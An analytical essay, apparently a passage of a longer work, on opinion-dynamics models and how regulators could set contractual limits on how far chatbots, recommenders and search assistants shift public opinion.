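A company could help to rule it out by accepting a limit on the average of its pushes instead of on each one. When everyone is equally stubborn and equally listened to, the average shift at each step is 0.7 times the previous average shift plus the average push. We can then treat the population as a single component and don't have to handle cycles inside it. The rule holds if each of the three companies keeps the signed average of its pushes between −0.003 and 0.003. A chatbot whose pushes of 0.01 have independent signs easily meets this limit, but one with a common slant of more than 0.003 doesn't.

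This restores the cancellation within each company but no longer protects individuals, because a company could push half its users up by 0.1 and the other half down by the same amount. Like a limit on the average lean of feeds, it fails if a company concentrates its pushes on influential people.

Separate limits do not let companies rely on their pushes cancelling out. Suppose the chatbot's average push is +0.012, the recommender's is −0.006, and the search assistant is neutral. The total is 0.006, which is within the limit of 0.009, so a central operator could approve it. If the recommender then corrects its slant, the total rises to 0.012 and the average shift approaches 0.04. Separate limits forbid this arrangement from the start because the chatbot's slant is safe only while the recommender pushes the other way.

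## What each contract must assume about how people update

A company can do its part by testing its product and staying under its limit, but Ann's and Ben's contracts hold only if the model correctly predicts how they react.

The proof doesn't need the whole Friedkin-Johnsen model, though. Compare opinions with and without the products, and suppose that at some step nobody's opinion differs between the two by more than δ. The proof needs a number r below 1 such that, leaving aside new pushes, nobody's opinion differs by more than rδ one step later. If the products push each person by at most b per step, the difference then never exceeds b / (1 − r), so a safe limit is

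b = (1 − r)ε.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model with equal stubbornness, r is 1 − λ and the formula becomes b = λε. But people could update in some other way and still satisfy the condition. It amounts to four assumptions about them:

- Everyone keeps some minimum weight on something the products can't move, such as an innate opinion.
- A change in other people's opinions never causes a larger change in one's own.
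- A small change in opinions doesn't suddenly alter who listens to whom.
- The weights don't respond to the products. They may vary for other reasons, as long as stubbornness stays above the minimum.

### When stubbornness is lower than assumed

In the group of three, everyone had stubbornness 0.5, and equal limits of 0.03 kept the average shift within 0.06. If stubbornness is really 0.3, the same pushes move the average shift towards 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.10, and it passes 0.06 at step 3. The final shift is the bound times the assumed stubbornness divided by the true stubbornness, so an error of the same size has a larger effect when stubbornness is low. Assuming 0.5 when the true value is 0.4 allows a shift 25% above the bound, while assuming 0.2 when it is 0.1 allows a shift of twice the bound.

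If nobody is stubborn, the effects of pushes never fade, so the regulator could grant only a lifetime allowance. Spread over ten years, an allowance of 0.03 is about 0.000008 per day.

Stubbornness also protects the bound only if innate opinions stay fixed. That seems reasonable for an afternoon's discussion, but less so for years of daily chatbot use. Suppose everyone has stubbornness 0.3, the products push each person by the permitted 0.009 per day, and each innate opinion moves 1% of the way towards the person's current opinion every day. The average shift passes 0.03 on day 10 and reaches about 0.13 after a year. On day 10, the standard model, which keeps innate opinions fixed, predicts a shift of 0.029 instead of 0.030, so the regulator could not tell from any poll that innate opinions are moving.

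### When products change how people listen

A product can also move opinions by changing the weights. Suppose a man's innate opinion is 0.2 and his friends' opinions average 0.6. A chatbot lowers his stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.2 by encouraging him to take other people's views more seriously. His next opinion is then 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04 higher than it would have been, which is more than four times the joint limit of 0.009, even if the chatbot has never mentioned the carbon tax. A chatbot that made him more stubborn by the same amount would lower his next opinion by 0.04.

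The derivation's definition of a push includes such effects, so the proof still holds if the company counts them. But the company can't calculate them from its product alone, because the same advice has no effect on someone who already agrees with their friends and a large effect on someone who doesn't.

Ordinary content raises a similar difficulty. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) presents a model of endless video feeds in which a user's opinion determines how long they watch a video, and the watching time determines how far the video shifts their opinion. In its simulations, populations that started neutral were more likely to become polarized than others, while exposure didn't worsen polarization where it already existed. Starting opinions cancel out of the shift equation, but in a model like this a company would need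 them to calculate how hard its videos push.

### Thresholds

Bounded-confidence models break the proof more severely. In these models, people take account only of opinions within a fixed distance of their own. Suppose that distance is 0.20, everyone in a crowd holds the opinion 0.40, and a television host never moves from 0.61. The host is 0.21 away, so the crowd ignores him and stays at 0.40.

If the products now push everyone in the crowd once, by 0.01, the crowd moves to 0.41 and the host comes within reach. If each person gives him a weight of 0.1 from then on, the crowd moves to 0.43, then 0.448, and eventually to 0.61. A single push of 0.01 has produced a shift of 0.21, seven times a bound of 0.03. A push of 0.009 would have left the host out of reach and the crowd at 0.409.

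Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because for any limit there is some distance between opinions at which one permitted push is enough to cross a threshold. The shift equation fails because the weights depend on opinions, so subtracting the baseline no longer removes the opinions. A regulator could still use fixed weights if nobody were close to a threshold. When two people may each shift by up to 0.03, the gap between them changes by at most 0.06, so only gaps between 0.14 and 0.26 can cross a reach of 0.20. But if opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 19% of pairs have a gap in that range.

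Chance events complicate the question of blame. The review *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which small random changes eventually bring separate clusters of opinion within reach of each other, and the clusters merge. With such noise, the crowd might eventually have joined the host at 0.61 without any products. The push would then only have made the move happen earlier, but the population bound would still fail in the meantime because it applies at every step.

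Flache and colleagues also describe models in which people move away from those they strongly disagree with. In one version, influence is proportional to 1 − 2d, where d is the gap between two opinions, so it becomes repulsive when the gap exceeds 0.5. Someone at 0.195 who listens to a fixed source at 0.70 moves down to 0. A push of 0.01 takes the same person to 0.205, and the source then draws them up to 0.70. The evidence for this repulsion is weak, however. Early experiments seemed to find it, but critics pointed out flaws in their methods, and more recent experiments designed to avoid those flaws found no consistent effect.

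There is better evidence that like-minded people reinforce each other. In some experiments, discussion led groups to a more extreme position than most or even all of their members had held before, which averaging can't produce. One explanation is that people who agree give each other new arguments for the same side. If this reinforcement strengthened the influence of other people's shifts by a fifth, r would rise from 0.7 to 0.84 and the joint limit would fall from 0.009 to 0.0048. With an increase of more than 43%, r would exceed 1 and the proof would give no limit.

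### A gradual version of the threshold

Real people probably don't have an exact cut-off. The September 2026 analysis *On personal recommendations in social networks* therefore lets influence decline smoothly with distance. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and everyone receives the same recommended position u at every step. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them and the term

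u · exp(−α(u − x)²),

where x is the person's current opinion and α determines how quickly acceptance falls with distance.

With α = 4, the whole population can settle only on the recommended opinion u when u is below 0.7835. Above that value, it can also settle on a second opinion far from u. In the equation's solution for a population that starts at 0, a constant recommendation of 0.78 eventually brings everyone to 0.78, but a recommendation of 0.79 leaves them at about 0.17.

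The final opinion also depends on the starting one. With a recommendation of 0.9, a population that starts in agreement on an opinion below about 0.55 settles near 0.05, while one that starts in agreement above 0.55 settles at 0.9. Moving the starting opinion from 0.54 to 0.56 would therefore change the final opinion by 0.85.

The exact numbers deserve caution because the model pulls someone who completely rejects a recommendation towards the neutral point instead of leaving them where they are. This happens because the recommendation term becomes 0, which is also why the second outcome is so close to 0.

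The model also shows that contracts don't require people to average opinions in a fixed way. If everyone gives half the weight to the opinions around them and the constant recommendation is 0.4, r is about 0.84. A bound of 0.03 on this scale then allows additional pushes of about 0.0047 per step. This calculation works for recommendations below about 0.58. Between about 0.58 and 0.7835, the population can still agree on only one opinion, but the proof no longer gives a limit.

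Thresholds offer little protection against a recommender that adapts to each person. In the same analysis, the fastest policy for moving everyone to 1 is to recommend a position somewhat ahead of each person's current opinion. Someone at 0 receives 0.35, someone at 0.5 receives 0.68, and anyone above 0.875 receives 1. The policy works from any starting point. It requires only the person's own opinion and α, so several companies could follow it without coordinating. If they don't know α exactly, they can use its highest plausible value, and the policy will still work, but more slowly.

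### The evidence on averaging

*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) observes that studies of bounded confidence rarely take their parameters from data, so it is hard to say whether thresholds matter in practice. A reach of 0.20, for example, is a modeling choice.

Flache and colleagues find many theoretical models but very little empirical work, and conclude that the models can't yet reliably predict how influence will operate in a particular real setting. Small changes in assumptions can greatly change the predictions, as the crowd at 0.40 illustrates. A model that works in one setting may also fail in another. For example, social influence appears to be stronger face to face than through a computer.

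A February 2026 paper by Moor-Smith and Carpentras, *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, supports the sceptics. They tested two bounded-confidence models and two models with more psychological detail. They fitted each model to the early part of a series of opinion data, then used it to predict each later survey from the one before. They scored each model by comparing its errors with those of a forecast of no change. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than that forecast, and a negative score means worse.

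They first tried the procedure on data generated by the models themselves, where it generally recovered the dynamics if opinions changed enough. They then tried it on six series with large changes from the European Social Survey, which has interviewed people roughly every two years since 2002. The series included attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom, trust in other people in Hungary and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. No model consistently beat a forecast of no change. The fitting procedure usually "froze" the models, for instance by reducing people's reach almost to zero so that nobody influenced anybody.

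The Friedkin-Johnsen model was not among the four, so the test doesn't refute it. Each round of the survey also covers different people, which hides individual changes, and the scoring penalizes models with a lot of randomness. One of the psychological models did worse than the forecast of no change in 72% of runs, even on data it had generated with the same parameters. Still, one of the failed models took its rule for individual updating from experiments, so good experimental evidence about how individuals react doesn't guarantee good predictions for a country.

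This matters because the evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen model comes largely from experiments. Davidson and Ye cite work by Friedkin and Johnsen and by Friedkin and Bullo as extensive empirical support for it. In a small group, researchers can record every member's opinion throughout a discussion and so estimate each person's stubbornness and the weights they give to others. These estimates are much closer to what the contracts need than national survey data, but they describe particular people discussing particular issues. If influence is weaker online, stubbornness measured face to face would be too low for online discussions, and the resulting limits would be too strict. It is less clear what either setting implies about conversations with a chatbot.

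Lasting disagreement does not show that people are stubborn either. Abelson asked in the 1960s why communities stay divided when repeated averaging leads to consensus. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, list stubbornness as one answer, alongside missing links between groups, bounded confidence and negative influence. Of these, only stubbornness makes the effects of old pushes fade from the population as a whole.

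Stable opinions are no more informative. Without the products, two populations could show the same distribution of opinions in a survey every year and still need very different limits. In one, everyone has stubbornness 1, so each push disappears after one step and the joint limit can be as high as ε. In the other, everyone has stubbornness 0 and listens only to themselves, so every push lasts forever and no constant push is safe.

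*Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes calibration, which estimates a model's parameters from data, from validation, which tests its predictions. A regulator would need calibration to estimate λ and validation to check whether a population that receives known pushes stays within the predicted shift.

### What yes-or-no answers can settle

Data on real opinions is often coarse. A platform may have only a few posts from each person and know only whether each post favors or opposes the tax. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (April 2026) develops a way to check the model against such data. It assumes that a person answers yes when their opinion is at least 0.5 and no otherwise.

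Given an estimate of the influence matrix, a solver searches a finite grid of stubbornness values and starting opinions for a combination that reproduces the recorded answers to within a small error. If it finds none, no Friedkin-Johnsen model in the range the grid covers can reproduce the answers to within a slightly smaller error. A match shows only that the model may be consistent with the data.

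Many combinations of parameters can match the same record of answers. In a simulation with ten people, the solver found several sets of parameters that fitted all their answers over nine steps. This ambiguity can be serious for the population bound. Suppose everyone starts at 0.40 and the products push each person by 0.009 per step. With stubbornness 0.3, the population settles at 0.43 and the bound of 0.03 holds. With stubbornness 0.1, it settles at 0.49, a shift of 0.09, which breaks the bound. Everybody answers no at every step in both cases, so the records are identical.

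The method also requires enough stubbornness for differences to shrink over time, so it can't test the case in which nobody is stubborn. It assumes that few people have opinions close to 0.5, although those people's answers are the most likely to reveal a small shift. The experiments so far use only simulated data.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots can measure a push more directly. Researchers randomly assign some people to discuss an issue with a chatbot and others to a control group, then compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. The control group provides the baseline that a pollster can't observe. If they ask both groups again some weeks later, they also learn how much of the effect remains.

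Suppose a conversation about the carbon tax raises people's opinions by 0.05, and 0.02 remains after 30 days. If the effect fades at a constant rate, people keep about 97% of it from one day to the next. If everyone is equally stubborn, λ can be at most 0.03 per day, and the joint limit at most 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 per day.

That is an upper bound on stubbornness, but the contracts need a lower bound. The effect may have faded partly because participants talked to friends who had not taken part and who pulled them back toward their old opinions. If a product persuades everyone, the friends' opinions have moved too, so they no longer pull in the old direction.

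Suppose everyone in one population has stubbornness 0.3 and otherwise listens only to themselves, while in another nobody is stubborn but each person gives 30% of the weight to friends. If researchers persuade a single person in either population, about 70% of the effect remains a day later. If they persuade everyone, 70% remains in the stubborn population and 100% in the other. To tell the populations apart, researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends or whole towns to the chatbot and track the average opinion.

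The timing of follow-ups also matters. If the effect of 0.05 faded at a constant rate, it would fall to 0.02 after one month and 0.008 after two. If it were still 0.02 after two months, part of it might be permanent, which would happen if the conversation had changed people's innate opinions. The regulator would then need a lifetime allowance for that part.

An experiment also measures the effect of a conversation that the researchers arranged, so the regulator has to know how often such conversations happen. If 1% of the population has one each day, the average push is 0.0005 per day. With λ = 0.03 and everyone listened to equally, the average shift approaches about 0.017, which is within the bound. Yet the push from each conversation is more than fifty times an individual limit of 0.0009. If the company doesn't concentrate on influential people, a limit on the average push would suit this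 case better than a limit on each push. The calculation also assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which an experiment with one conversation can't show.

### Networks of language models

Researchers can test AI agents much more directly than people. They can run the same network many times, with and without a push, and so estimate the baseline itself. Contracts for a population of AI agents could therefore rest on firmer evidence.

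In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (June 2026) studied how language-model agents update their opinions. They placed 30 agents in a simulated network, gave each a starting stance on climate change, vaccines or gun control, and let them write posts in response to one another. All agents in a network used the same language model, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3 family. A separate program scored the stance of each post, and the researchers fitted eight models of opinion change to the scores.

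The Friedkin-Johnsen model was barely more accurate than the DeGroot model. The weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the instructions repeatedly restated each agent's assigned stance. Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents improved the predictions. That opinion depended on the language model and the topic. The pull's weight ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, and including it reduced the error in the average opinion by up to 88%. Giving more weight to like-minded agents made almost no difference, and fitting a separate weight for every link did not improve predictions much on new runs.

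A pull towards a fixed opinion makes old pushes fade, just as an innate opinion does. The weights on the shared opinion and the starting opinion add up to between 0.17 and 0.39, depending on the model and topic. If the calculation leaves out the small preference for like-minded agents, a bound of 0.03 would allow pushes of about 0.005 to 0.012 per step.

But a company can move this anchor by replacing the model. On climate change, the fitted values imply that agents whose starting opinions are neutral on average would settle near 0.34 with Gemma 3 and near 0.63 with Llama 3.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching every agent from Gemma 3 to Llama 3.1 would shift the average by about 0.29, or 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is five times the carbon-tax bound, and it would require no persuasive messages from outside the network.

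Probine and colleagues caution that the shared opinion may partly reflect their instructions to the agents or how they scored posts, and that they tested each combination of model and topic on only eight starting configurations. They also advise against assuming that language-model simulations reproduce how people update. A regulator who estimated human stubbornness from simulated people might mostly measure the language model's opinions.

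## What each contract must assume about who influences whom

Each person has a single stubbornness value, but the influence matrix has an entry for every pair of people. Whether everyone gets the same limit determines how much of the matrix the contracts need.

### Equal limits need no map

Suppose the products may push each person by at most b per step, and nobody's stubbornness is below some positive number λ_min. Write m(t) for the largest shift of anyone in the population at step t. Everyone that person i listens to has shifted by at most m(t). The weights W_ij sum to 1, so the weighted average of those people's opinions has also shifted by at most m(t), however person i divides the weight among them. Therefore

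|e_i(t+1)| ≤ (1 − λ_i) m(t) + b ≤ (1 − λ_min) m(t) + b.

Without new pushes, at most a fraction r = 1 − λ_min of the largest shift therefore remains after each step. The earlier formula b = (1 − r)ε then becomes b = λ_min ε. Nobody's shift ever exceeds b/λ_min, so this limit guarantees the population bound for any influence matrix.

When everyone is equally stubborn, this is also the loosest equal limit. If the products push everyone by b in the same direction, opinions shift by exactly the same amount in a village of mutual friends as among a million followers of one celebrity.

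With a joint limit, one very persuadable person sets the limit for everybody. If a single user has stubbornness 0.01 and all others have 0.3, the joint limit falls from 0.009 to 0.0003. The individual limits λ_i ε from the derivation avoid this problem. They are close to a result in *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (Proskurnikov, Tempo and colleagues, 2017), which proves that if everyone's innate and starting opinions change by amounts between m and M, so does everyone's opinion at every later step. A constant push of λ_i ε has the same effect as moving person i's innate opinion by ε. The 2017 result keeps the change in innate opinions constant, whereas the contracts also cover pushes that vary from step to step.

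### What a map allows, and what a wrong map costs

A regulator might want to protect some people more than others and let the companies push the rest harder. Without a map, this always lowers the total push. If everyone has stubbornness λ, the worst network is one in which everybody listens only to the person with the highest limit. The average shift then approaches

(average limit) + ((1 − λ)/λ) × (highest limit).

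In the group of three with λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.06, equal limits allow 0.030 each, or 0.090 in total. If person 1 gets no push and the regulator has no map, the other two can get only 0.036 each, or 0.072 in total. With the map, they could get 0.054 each, or 0.108 in total.

That gain depends on the map being right. The limits of 0, 0.054 and 0.054 assume that person 1 is the hub, the one the other two listen to. Suppose person 2 is really the hub, and persons 1 and 3 listen only to person 2. Person 2's network weight is then 0.889 instead of 0.556, and the average shift approaches

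0.889 × 0.054 + 0.556 × 0.054 = 0.078.

The average passes 0.06 at step 3, although every company has kept to its limits. It goes higher under some other maps. For example, if persons 2 and 3 listen only to each other and person 1 listens to them, the average approaches 0.090. Equal limits of 0.030 would have kept it within 0.06 in all of these cases.

A regulator with several plausible maps can require the limits to satisfy the condition for each one. But if any of the three people might be the hub, meeting all three conditions lowers the total back to 0.090, so the regulator might as well set equal limits.

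### Links that change for outside reasons

Who influences whom changes as people change jobs or fall out with friends. The proof for equal limits uses only the weights at the current step, which sum to 1 whichever people they belong to. The limits therefore still hold if the links change every day, provided they would have changed in the same way without the products. Limits based on network weights may not hold after the links change. For example, if the hub moves from person 1 to person 2 in June, limits based on a map drawn in May use the wrong weights.

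Changing links also make an earlier condition insufficient. With fixed links, old pushes fade even if some people have no stubbornness, as long as those people listen, directly or through others, to somebody who has some. Proskurnikov and colleagues give an example with changing links in which this fails. Person 1 never changes opinion, and persons 2 and 3 have no stubbornness. On even days, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 only to person 2. On odd days, person 2 listens only to person 3, and person 3 only to person 1.

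If either arrangement were permanent, a daily push of 0.001 on persons 2 and 3 would never shift anyone by more than 0.002. When the two arrangements alternate, person 3 takes on person 2's previous shift on even days and passes it back on odd days, so person 1's fixed opinion never reduces it. Person 2's shift grows by 0.002 every two days, and the average of the three passes 0.03 on day 90. A regulator who expects links to change should therefore rely on a minimum stubbornness for everyone rather than on indirect contact with stubborn people.

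### Links that change because of the products

The equal-limit proof also assumes that the products don't affect the links. Write W⁰_ij for the weight that person i would have given to person j without the products, and W_ij for the actual weight. Subtracting the baseline now gives

e_i(t+1) = (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W⁰_ij e_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j (W_ij − W⁰_ij) x_j(t) + u_i(t).

The new middle term measures how far person i's opinion moves because the weights changed, even if no message from a product has persuaded anybody. The broad definition of a push includes this movement, but a company that tests only the persuasive effect of its own content will miss it.

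Weights can depend on opinions, as they do in bounded-confidence models. No single company then controls the middle term, so the regulator has to allow for it. Suppose that whenever opinions have shifted by up to 0.01, people move at most 1% of their weight to accounts whose opinions differ by 0.2 from those of the accounts they leave. The extra term is then at most a fifth of the shift that people already pass on. With λ = 0.3, the joint limit falls to 0.0048, the same as with the reinforcement between like-minded people. There is no such bound when weights change suddenly at a threshold.

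A recommender can change the weights directly. Mariano and Frasca keep the links fixed and treat a recommendation as an added input, but in *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (2025) the recommender steers opinions by altering the weights themselves. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, give a formula for adding accounts to a user's feed. If the new accounts receive a share s of the user's weight, every existing account keeps 1 − s of its former weight, so the row still sums to 1. Putting this into the middle term gives

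(1 − λ_i) × s × (average opinion of the new accounts − average opinion of the old ones).

The two averages can differ by at most 1, the whole length of the scale. For a user with λ = 0.3, replacing a tenth of what they see can therefore shift their opinion by up to 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07 in one step, nearly eight times the joint limit of 0.009. Someone who follows nine accounts and gives them equal weight replaces a tenth of their feed by accepting just one suggested account.

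The extreme case needs the old accounts at one end of the scale and the new ones at the other, but a recommender can also choose which friends' weights to reduce. Suppose half of a user's friends are at 0.2 and half at 0.8. Giving new accounts at 0.8 a tenth of the weight and shrinking all the friends' weights equally pushes the user by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.021. If the recommender takes the whole tenth from the friends at 0.2, the push is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.042. It can do this without new accounts by showing more posts from the friends at 0.8, in which case every post in the feed would be a friend's sincere opinion.

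### An extra clause for recommenders

A recommender's contract therefore needs a clause that counts changed links towards its limit. At every step and for every user, the effect of the recommender's own content plus

(1 − λ_min) × (share of weight moved) × (distance between the average positions of what it added and what it removed)

must stay within the company's limit for that user. With λ_min = 0.3 and a limit of 0.003, a recommender that replaces a tenth of the feed and has no content of its own may replace it only with accounts whose average position is within 0.043 of what it removed. A company that can't score positions has to assume a distance of 1, and may then move only 0.43% of the weight.

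The clause must compare the feed with the baseline links, not with yesterday's feed. Otherwise, a recommender could move 0.4% of the weight every day and replace a third of the feed in about 100 days without breaking its limit. A lasting change also counts at every step, because if a user accepts a suggestion in January and still follows the account in June, the link influences the user every day in between.

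With this clause, equal limits hold as before, because the baseline weights also sum to 1. Unequal limits become harder to justify, because the network weights have to come from W⁰, which describes the network as it would be without the recommender. Platform data shows only the network that the recommender has already changed. Rewriting the equation with the actual weights in the first term puts the baseline opinions in the middle term, and nobody can observe those either.

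Experiments on simulated opinions suggest that links deserve this attention. Biondi and colleagues looked for links to add that would move the median opinion across a threshold and so reverse the majority. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, but their approximate methods often succeeded. On a network of political blogs, one method reversed the majority by adding about 11% more links, while none of the tested methods that changed individual people instead of links succeeded. The population bound might not prevent such a reversal. If three people hold the opinions 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90, moving the first two to 0.51 reverses the majority but raises the average by only 0.013.

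### When the average stays still

Some changes to links can't move the final average opinion. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, add to the Friedkin-Johnsen model a "network administrator" who adjusts the strength of ties so that people see more content they agree with. Every tie is equally strong in both directions, and each person gives their innate opinion a weight of 1 before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The influences therefore cancel when added over the whole population, and the final average opinion always equals the average innate opinion. Polarization can still rise, and on networks from Reddit and Twitter it rose more than fortyfold when the administrator changed 40% of the total tie strength.

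Here polarization is the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. The administrator tried only to reduce disagreement between connected people, but this increased polarization because the easiest way is to weaken ties between those who disagree. Chitra and Musco found that a small change to the administrator's objective largely prevented the increase and left disagreement at most 5% higher.

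Mutual ties also make unequal limits much easier to set when the bound is on the average, because moving any one person's innate opinion by a given amount has the same effect on the final average. In terms of pushes, the network weight p_i is then 1/(nλ_i), so the average of b_i/λ_i must not exceed ε. The map therefore matters for the average because influence can be one-sided, as between a celebrity and followers.

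### Disagreement and the graph Laplacian

A regulator who also wants to limit disagreement needs different mathematics. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, study an adversary who wants to sow discord and doesn't care which side wins. Everyone starts at the same opinion, 0, and all ties are mutual. The adversary then moves each person's innate opinion by an amount s_i, subject to the budget

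s_1² + … + s_n² ≤ R².

Under this budget, moving 100 people by 0.01 costs as much as moving one person by 0.1.

The graph Laplacian L is a matrix that describes the ties. Each diagonal entry L_ii is the total strength of person i's ties, and each other entry L_ij is minus the strength of the tie between i and j. For any list of opinions z, the expression zᵀLz equals the sum over all ties of the tie's strength times (z_i − z_j)². Gaitonde and colleagues use this quadratic form as their measure of disagreement. Opinions settle at z = (I + L)⁻¹s, so the adversary tries to maximize

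sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹L(I + L)⁻¹s.

An eigenvector of L is a pattern of opinions that L only multiplies by a number μ, its eigenvalue. If the adversary uses the whole budget on one such pattern, social influence shrinks the pattern by a factor of 1 + μ, and the final disagreement is R² × μ/(1 + μ)². The fraction μ/(1 + μ)² is largest at μ = 1, where it equals 1/4, so the adversary can cause a disagreement of at most R²/4 on any network.

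In patterns with a small μ, large communities disagree with each other. Social influence reduces this disagreement slowly, but few ties cross the divide. In patterns with a large μ, close friends disagree, so the disagreement affects many ties, but the friends soon persuade each other. Which effect is larger depends on how much people listen to one another.

An example with two couples shows how the best pattern changes. Partners have a tie of strength 2, and each person also has a tie of strength 0.5 to one member of the other couple. The table gives the final disagreement as a fraction of R² when all ties are at full, a quarter or a fifth of their strength.

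| Pattern of innate opinions | μ at full strength | Full strength | A quarter | A fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One couple against the other | 1 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| Partners opposed, friends across couples agree | 4 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| Everyone opposed to partner and friend | 5 | 0.139 | 0.247 | 0.250 |

Each pattern is the adversary's best choice in one column. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that in every connected network, as the strength of all ties varies together, every eigenvector except the one in which everybody agrees becomes the adversary's best choice at some point. A defender therefore generally needs the whole map of who influences whom to find the worst attack.

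Other aims require less knowledge of the network. If the adversary wants to maximize the sum of polarization and disagreement, that sum is at most R²/(1 + μ₂), where μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue. μ₂ is small when the network splits into groups with few ties between them. If the adversary only wants to move opinions as far as possible from 0, the best plan is to move everyone equally, and the network makes no difference. This agrees with the equal-limit result for the average.

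### Local limits on disagreement

Local limits follow from the bound of Gaitonde and colleagues, although they don't write contracts themselves. If nobody's innate opinion may move by more than s, the budget R² is at most ns², so disagreement is at most ns²/4. Setting s = 2√(D/n) is therefore enough to keep disagreement at most D, and it corresponds to a constant push of at most λ_i s on person i. Calculating the push limits requires knowing each person's stubbornness, λ_i, but not who influences whom.

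Knowing the map allows unequal limits. In their version of the problem, a defender makes some people harder to influence than others. The budget becomes Σ q_i s_i² ≤ R², where the protection weights q_i have to sum to n. Gaitonde and colleagues find the best weights with a convex program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for the numbers q_i with the smallest sum such that

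Σ q_i s_i² ≥ sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹L(I + L)⁻¹s for every possible s,

and then scales them to sum to n. Before scaling, the same numbers give a rule for local limits. If the companies may move person i's innate opinion by at most s_i, then Σ q_i s_i² ≤ D keeps disagreement below D. The q_i do for disagreement what the network weights do for the average.

In a line of three people with ties of strength 1 between neighbors, the program gives 1/6 for the middle person and 1/4 for each end. Scaled to sum to 3, these values are 0.75 and 1.125, and they reduce the worst disagreement from 0.25R² to 0.22R². The ends need more protection than the middle because the most damaging attack pulls the ends in opposite directions and leaves the middle person alone.

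These limits require ties to be mutual, and the bound covers only the opinions people settle on, not how they reach them. Opinions may also form online while the disagreement that matters is between neighbors. In that case the regulator needs maps of both networks, and Gaitonde and colleagues find that the adversary usually gains from the difference between them.

The starting consensus matters most because, if opinions already differ, the increase in disagreement includes an extra term that multiplies the new push by the existing division. Suppose two friends with a tie of strength 0.5 have innate opinions 0.3 above and 0.3 below neutral, and a product moves each outwards by 0.03. Disagreement rises from 0.045 to 0.054. Starting from consensus, the same push would raise it by only 0.00045, about one twentieth as much. So a limit on disagreement depends on what people already think, whereas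 existing opinions cancel out of the limit on the average.

Equal limits handle polarization better if the regulator measures it by the standard deviation of opinions. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. If nobody has shifted by more than 0.03, the shifts have a standard deviation of at most 0.03, so the standard deviation of opinions can't change by more than that. This bound holds at every step, for any network and any starting opinions, and it covers altered links if the recommender's contract includes the extra clause. The fortyfold increase that Chitra and Musco found is more than sixfold in standard deviation. The limit rules out such a jump unless opinions were almost identical to begin with, because a change of 0.03 can then be a large multiple of the original standard deviation.

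### Estimating the map from platform data

A regulator who still wants unequal limits has to estimate who influences whom. Follower lists are easy to obtain, but *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) cautions that such networks record contact, which is only a proxy for how people change each other's opinions.

Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, examine how far estimates of influence can be off when a model is wrong about whom people pay attention to. A user may follow hundreds of accounts but see posts from only a few on a given day, and platform data rarely records which. Their model assumes that a person attends to one randomly chosen account at a time and then may or may not respond. When they generated artificial data from this model and fitted it with one that assumed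 people respond to the average of everyone they follow, the estimated strength of influence was 59% too low.

If a regulator treated the missing influence as stubbornness, the limits would be far too loose. Suppose people actually give 70% of the weight to others, but the regulator's estimate is 59% lower, about 29%. The regulator would then put stubbornness at 0.71 instead of 0.3 and set the joint limit at 0.021. The average shift would approach 0.07, more than twice the bound.

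Ignoring attention can even make attraction look like repulsion. Suppose a user at 0.40 has two friends, at 0.20 and 0.80. She reads a post by the first and moves to 0.38. Her friends' average is 0.50, so she appears to have moved away from it. Random attention does not itself invalidate equal limits, because the weights still sum to 1 when one account gets all the weight at each step.

Modelling attention improved predictions on 14 of 15 datasets, which included laboratory experiments, votes in the US Congress and social media. But on data from the Russian network VKontakte, which covered 5,067 changes of opinion and who was friends with whom, no model with social influence predicted the changes noticeably better than a model without it. Thompson and colleagues also fit one rule of influence for everybody, which is much easier than estimating a separate weight for each link, and they make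 no causal claims.

Friends may change their minds together because they resemble each other or have read the same news. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), which also uses VKontakte data, acknowledges that it can't fully rule out these explanations and that the researchers never saw the users' feeds.

Some influential people may not appear in the data. *Network Reconstruction in Consensus Algorithms with Hidden Agents* (2026) tests whether an observer can infer a hidden leader from the followers' behaviour. In simulation, the method recovered the links between agents well, but it estimated a parameter of the leader's behaviour at −0.371 when the true value was −0.435, an error of about 15%. The simulated agents followed a known type of rule, so errors for people would probably be larger. Nobody can calculate the error for a real population, because there is no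 true influence matrix to compare the estimate with.

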